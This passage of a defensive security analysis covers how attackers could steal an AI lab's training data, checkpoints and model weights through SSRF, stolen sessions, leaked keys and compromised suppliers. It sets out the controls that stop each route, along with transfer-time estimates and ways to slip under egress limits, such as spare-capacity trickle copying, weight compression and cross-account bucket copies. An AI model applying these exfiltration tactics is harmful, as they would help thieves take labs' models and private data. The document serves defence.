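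For this route to work, the attacker must reach a server that will pass a request to the metadata service, and the service must return the role's credentials. The role must have permission to read the bucket, and the bucket must accept requests from outside the lab's network. Requiring IMDSv2 would stop most of these attacks. If one still succeeded in getting credentials, roles with narrow permissions and a rule limiting the bucket to the lab's own network would still help.

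The final weights may be easier to reach through SSRF than the training data. The servers that answer users have a role that can read the weights, and they accept requests from the public. If the service also opens web links for users, it already sends requests to addresses that users choose, which is what an SSRF attack requires. The lab can remove most of this risk by opening links on a separate machine whose role can't read any storage bucket.

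Web crawlers that collect training data also visit addresses chosen by strangers. But if a hostile page sent a crawler to the metadata service, the reply would normally go into the lab's dataset, not to the attacker. Training machines usually don't accept requests from the internet. All three verdicts are inferences from the Capital One breach, where a server's role gave it access to data it had little reason to read.

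Attackers could use a related trick on researchers' machines by hiding code in a model. Aqua Security put malicious code in a model on Hugging Face and showed that SageMaker ran the code with the permissions of the user's SageMaker role when the user loaded the model. IMDSv2 would not help, because the code is already running on the machine. In the example lab, a researcher who tested such a model could give an attacker both the training data and the checkpoints.

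### A stolen employee password or session

At this lab, a thief with a stolen password also needs the second proof of identity. A session token copied from an employee's infected computer gets around that requirement. The thief can then read the bucket only if the employee has permission to read it, the token is still valid, and the lab accepts the token from the thief's location. Requiring a hardware security key for each sensitive action would block this route in most cases. Accepting sessions only from the lab's own network would stop a thief who used the token from elsewhere.

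A thief with a researcher's stolen login could read both training data and checkpoints, because researchers need both for daily work. This is an inference from the Snowflake thefts, in which the thieves could read whatever the employee could.

A researcher's session can't read the final weights directly, so the thief would have to obtain more permissions first. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gained such permissions in a 2020 test for a customer with more than 500 developers and nearly 1,000 roles. The testers started with an ordinary developer's role, which let them start a new server and attach any role in the account to it. They attached a role with administrator rights and collected its credentials from the metadata service. Some roles in the production account also trusted users in the development account, which weakened the separation between the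 two.

One test from 2020 can't establish how often this would work at an AI lab. RAND's experts put the chance of a criminal group expanding its access at over 80%, but that estimate is also for an average company. Experts judge that an attacker could reach the final weights only if the lab has made a second mistake, such as letting research accounts take on roles in the account that holds the weights.

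### A leaked access key

A stolen access key can expose a lab's stored weights or training data only if it still works when the thief tries it, its owner has permission to read the bucket and use the encryption key, and the bucket accepts requests from anywhere. MFA usually doesn't apply to access keys. The best control is to have programs use roles instead, and to restrict the IP addresses from which any remaining keys work.

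A lab's keys can also be stolen through software it installs. In March 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that routes requests to AI models, was available for about 40 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the thieves' archive contains 433,909 files and includes AWS keys. The security company that analysed it could not match many of the files to an owner, so some companies may not know they need to replace their keys.

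The owner of a stolen key sometimes has a few days before the heaviest misuse begins. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two cases in which thieves took a company's key from an AI hosting platform. Somebody tested each key within 30 minutes, but large-scale use started on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. These thieves wanted to run models, whereas a thief who wanted files could start copying as soon as the key worked.

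Leaked credentials can expose a lab's training data and checkpoints. An unnamed Forbes AI 50 company's leaked keys exposed the training data behind many private models. Leaked Hugging Face tokens gave access to more than 10,000 private models, which may have included finished models as well as checkpoints, and Lanyado's team downloaded one of them. The same tokens suggest that a leaked key could expose a lab's final weights if it had permission to read them, but in the example lab only roles should have that permission.

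An intruder with a key can also open copies that the lab has forgotten. Ramel (2019) reported that an intruder at the security company Imperva used an AWS key to open a database snapshot. A lab's snapshot of a training machine could contain a checkpoint, and the access rules on the checkpoint bucket would not protect that copy.

Other keys give access to a model's answers but not its files. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left on GitHub. Anyone who found it could send questions to at least 60 private models, some of which seemed to have been trained on SpaceX or Tesla data. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April.

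### A supplier's trusted role or token

The October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs AI models for other companies, is the closest public precedent for the example. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials. It first reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets, but later found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to its statement in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

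ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* uses the phrase "incomplete model weights", which could mean models still in training or files with parts missing. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes partially created models, which would make the weights checkpoints. Either way, an intruder reached some customers' weights through a company those customers had trusted with them.

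An outside supplier can be part of an AI developer's training process. Willison (2026) quotes a statement by Kimi, a Chinese AI developer, that the coding company Cursor used Fireworks' hosted platform for its work on Kimi's model. A supplier that hosts training needs to read the training data and save checkpoints, so the developer can't protect those files by denying the supplier access.

The lab can limit what the supplier sees. Uber had built a separate storage area for Fireworks' work, and the thief's credentials did not give access to any of Uber's other systems. The thief still took images of drivers' licences from that area on 7 October, one day after Fireworks discovered the intrusion and two days before it told Uber. Uber's alerts were on but did not go off, because the credentials were valid and the data was transferred along a permitted path.

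David (2026) points out in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the public statements don't confirm that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion. On 24 October an attacker also got into Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them, so a lab may depend on the security of its suppliers' suppliers.

A thief can reach a bucket this way only if the supplier's stolen credential works, the lab's trust policy or key accepts it, and the role can read that bucket. The lab loses less if the bucket holds only the files for the current job. Allowing the role to be used only from the supplier's normal IP addresses would stop a thief who worked from elsewhere, as at Qubole, but not one who ran commands on the supplier's own machines.

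An attacker could reach training data and checkpoints through a supplier, as the Fireworks case showed. The same case suggests that an attacker could reach the final weights this way only if a supplier stores or runs the finished model. No supplier does either for the example lab.

### The verdicts together

These verdicts assume that the attacker meets the conditions described for each route.

| Route | Control that breaks it | Training data | Checkpoints | Final weights |
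|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bucket or sharing link | Block on public access; separate account for published files | Within reach; inferred from Veritone | Within reach; inferred from Microsoft | Unlikely; expert judgement |
| Server tricked into giving up its role | IMDSv2, with narrow roles as a second defence | Depends on the server's role; inferred from Capital One | Harder, as few such servers face the internet; inferred from Capital One | Within reach if a public-facing server loads them; inferred from Capital One |
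| Stolen password or session | Hardware security key for each sensitive action | Within reach; inferred from Snowflake | Within reach; inferred from Snowflake | Only after a second mistake; expert judgement |
| Leaked access key | Roles instead of keys; address limits | Within reach; shown by the Forbes AI 50 company | Within reach; shown by the Hugging Face tokens | Only if a key can read them; inferred from the Hugging Face tokens |
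| Supplier's role or token | Separate bucket for each job; address limits | Within reach; shown at Fireworks | Within reach; shown at Fireworks | Only if a supplier holds them; inferred from Fireworks |

### Is training data easier to reach?

More people, programs and suppliers read training data than final weights, so the data should be easier to steal. As a rough calculation, suppose each identity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having its credentials stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n identities has its credentials stolen is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 39% for the 500 identities that can read the training data, 18% for the 200 that can read checkpoints and 2% for the 20 that can read the final weights.

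Real losses aren't independent, since one poisoned package can expose hundreds of programs at once. The gap also shrinks if the same administrators control all three buckets. And the calculation assumes every identity is equally exposed, which is wrong for the servers that answer users, where the expectation can fail completely.

The cases support the expectation less clearly than the arithmetic does. Lanyado's tokens gave access to more than four times as many private models as datasets, though people may keep more models than datasets on Hugging Face. Fireworks reported that the intruder reached both. Cases involving training data may also become public more often, because the data can contain personal details whose loss companies must report.

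The larger gap in the example is between final weights and checkpoints. Checkpoints are as easy to reach as training data by four of the five routes, and a late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model. If 200 identities can read last week's checkpoint, restricting the final weights to 20 does little to protect the model. Moving late checkpoints into the restricted bucket would probably improve security more than adding another control to the final weights.

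### How long the copying takes

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring them at 10 gigabits a second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

A full checkpoint is bigger because a common training method also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages for it, called the *optimiser state*. If each of these three numbers takes four bytes, the total with the original two bytes is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes. A text corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, would take about 60 terabytes before compression, at about four bytes per token.

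| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit | At 100 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One's stolen data, on a guess of 1 kilobyte per person | 0.1 TB | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Files an attacker claimed from the European Commission in 2026 | 0.35 TB | 5 minutes | 47 minutes | 7.8 hours |
| Final weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
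| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 31 hours | 13 days |
| Text corpus | 60 TB | 13 hours | 5.6 days | 56 days |

The European Commission figure is the attacker's own claim, reported in The Tech Portal's *European Commission hit by data breach in AWS cloud system, launches investigation* (2026). The times are minimums for a single machine, because real connections rarely run at full speed. A thief using several machines at once could finish sooner.

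The weights are about 20 times the guessed size of the Capital One data, but their size doesn't protect them much. The call records stolen from a Snowflake customer in 2024 may have come to 2.5 terabytes, on a similar guess, so ordinary criminals have probably handled thefts this large. A thief also doesn't need the optimiser state to run a model, and can copy only the 2 terabytes of weights if the checkpoint stores the optimiser state in separate files.

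A slow theft would also work if nobody was watching. Capital One received its tip 117 days after the data was copied. In that time, a connection of 100 megabits a second could move about 126 terabytes, enough for the final weights, the checkpoint and the whole corpus. Copying only the weights would take about 1.6 megabits a second over the same period, which is slower than most home internet connections.

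### When an egress limit helps

An egress limit works best against an intruder who controls a server and must send the files out through the lab's own connections. AWS recommends controls on outgoing traffic for this reason, and Anthropic lists bandwidth limits among its protections for weights.

A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers the lab sends its users. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. If the limit were just high enough for the users, a thief who took over the entire connection could therefore copy out the model in about a day. A commenter on the same post objected that somebody would notice if every user's request failed for 24 hours.

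A careful thief would use only the spare capacity under the lab's traffic limit. Suppose normal traffic is 1 terabyte a day and the lab sets the limit 20% higher to allow for busy periods. The thief could take 0.2 terabytes a day without exceeding the limit, so stealing the 2-terabyte model would take 10 days. If the lab compressed its text to a tenth of the size and lowered the limit to match, the theft would take 100 days. But a thief who can run programs on the server can also compress the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut them to 0.5 terabytes and the theft to 25 days, with some loss of model quality.

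None of this slows a thief who uses stolen credentials from outside the lab's network. S3 sends the files directly to whoever requests them, so they never pass through the lab's servers, where the limit applies. For the limit to slow such a thief, the lab has to configure the bucket to refuse requests from outside its network.

Even then, a thief inside the network may be able to copy the files without sending them over the lab's connections. S3 can copy files between buckets that belong to different customers, so the thief could use it to copy the weights into a bucket in their own AWS account. The data would move within Amazon's systems, and the thief could download the copy later.

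Copying files straight from the lab's bucket to a thief's requires a role that can read the first and write to the second. The thief can set their own bucket to accept the copy, but the lab's rules must also allow it. A role that may write to any bucket, such as SageMaker's old default, should be able to make the copy, while one limited to named buckets would fail. The lab can block such copies with a rule across all its accounts that forbids writing to buckets it doesn't own.

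Attackers have stolen data by copying it within a cloud. A list of incidents on Ecosyste.ms, a mirror of ramimac's catalogue, cites a lawsuit over the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, in which Russian military intelligence copied server snapshots into its own AWS accounts. Snapshots have separate sharing settings from buckets, so a rule on buckets would not have prevented this. In 2025, thieves used a similar method to move Snowflake data directly into their own S3 buckets.

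### What a thief would still need

Someone who has the weights still needs machines to run them. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips just to hold the weights. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so that means four servers. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on seven chips, so one server would be enough. A company or government could buy the hardware, and a criminal could rent it or use a victim's account.

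The thief also needs software that matches how the model's layers fit together and how it splits text into tokens. Labs may store these details beside the weights, and a skilled engineer could work out some of any that were missing. These obstacles are small compared with training the model from scratch.

Stolen training data is less immediately useful to a rival than stolen weights, because the rival would still have to pay for the training. But private conversations and licensed text are valuable even to a thief who never trains a model. Secrets in the data can also give a thief access to other systems, as happened at Cursor.

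### Changing the data takes write access

Reading a file and changing it require separate permissions, so none of the verdicts above mean that a thief could tamper with the lab's data. In Cursor's breach, for example, the attacker started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the key opened a read-only bucket of records from coding sessions, which meant the attacker could copy the records but not alter them.

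The limit on the first key worked, but some of the records contained valid credentials, which let the attacker get around it and into other systems at Cursor. There the attacker found another credential that could change files, and on 29 October used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's software marketplace with a malicious version (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Up to 5,000 developers received the malicious version in the roughly 11 hours before Cursor removed it.

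Write access can also lead to read access. Many AWS services run scripts that they fetch from buckets. Aqua Security found that someone who could change those scripts could make the services run new code with the services' permissions, which are often broader than that person's own. A program that only needs to save its results should therefore write to its own bucket, separate from any files that other programs run.

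In the example lab, the training program only needs to read the filtered data, but the filtering program and the supplier that labels the data both need write access. The lab can have the supplier write to a separate bucket and check the labels before moving them into the main one. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each approved file where the supplier can't write, and check the files against these fingerprints before training begins.

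Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the July intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A company can check for tampering directly if it has hashes of its files; otherwise it has to rely on its logs. Hashes don't help if the files were altered before the lab approved them, which is easier for an attacker who controls the supplier.
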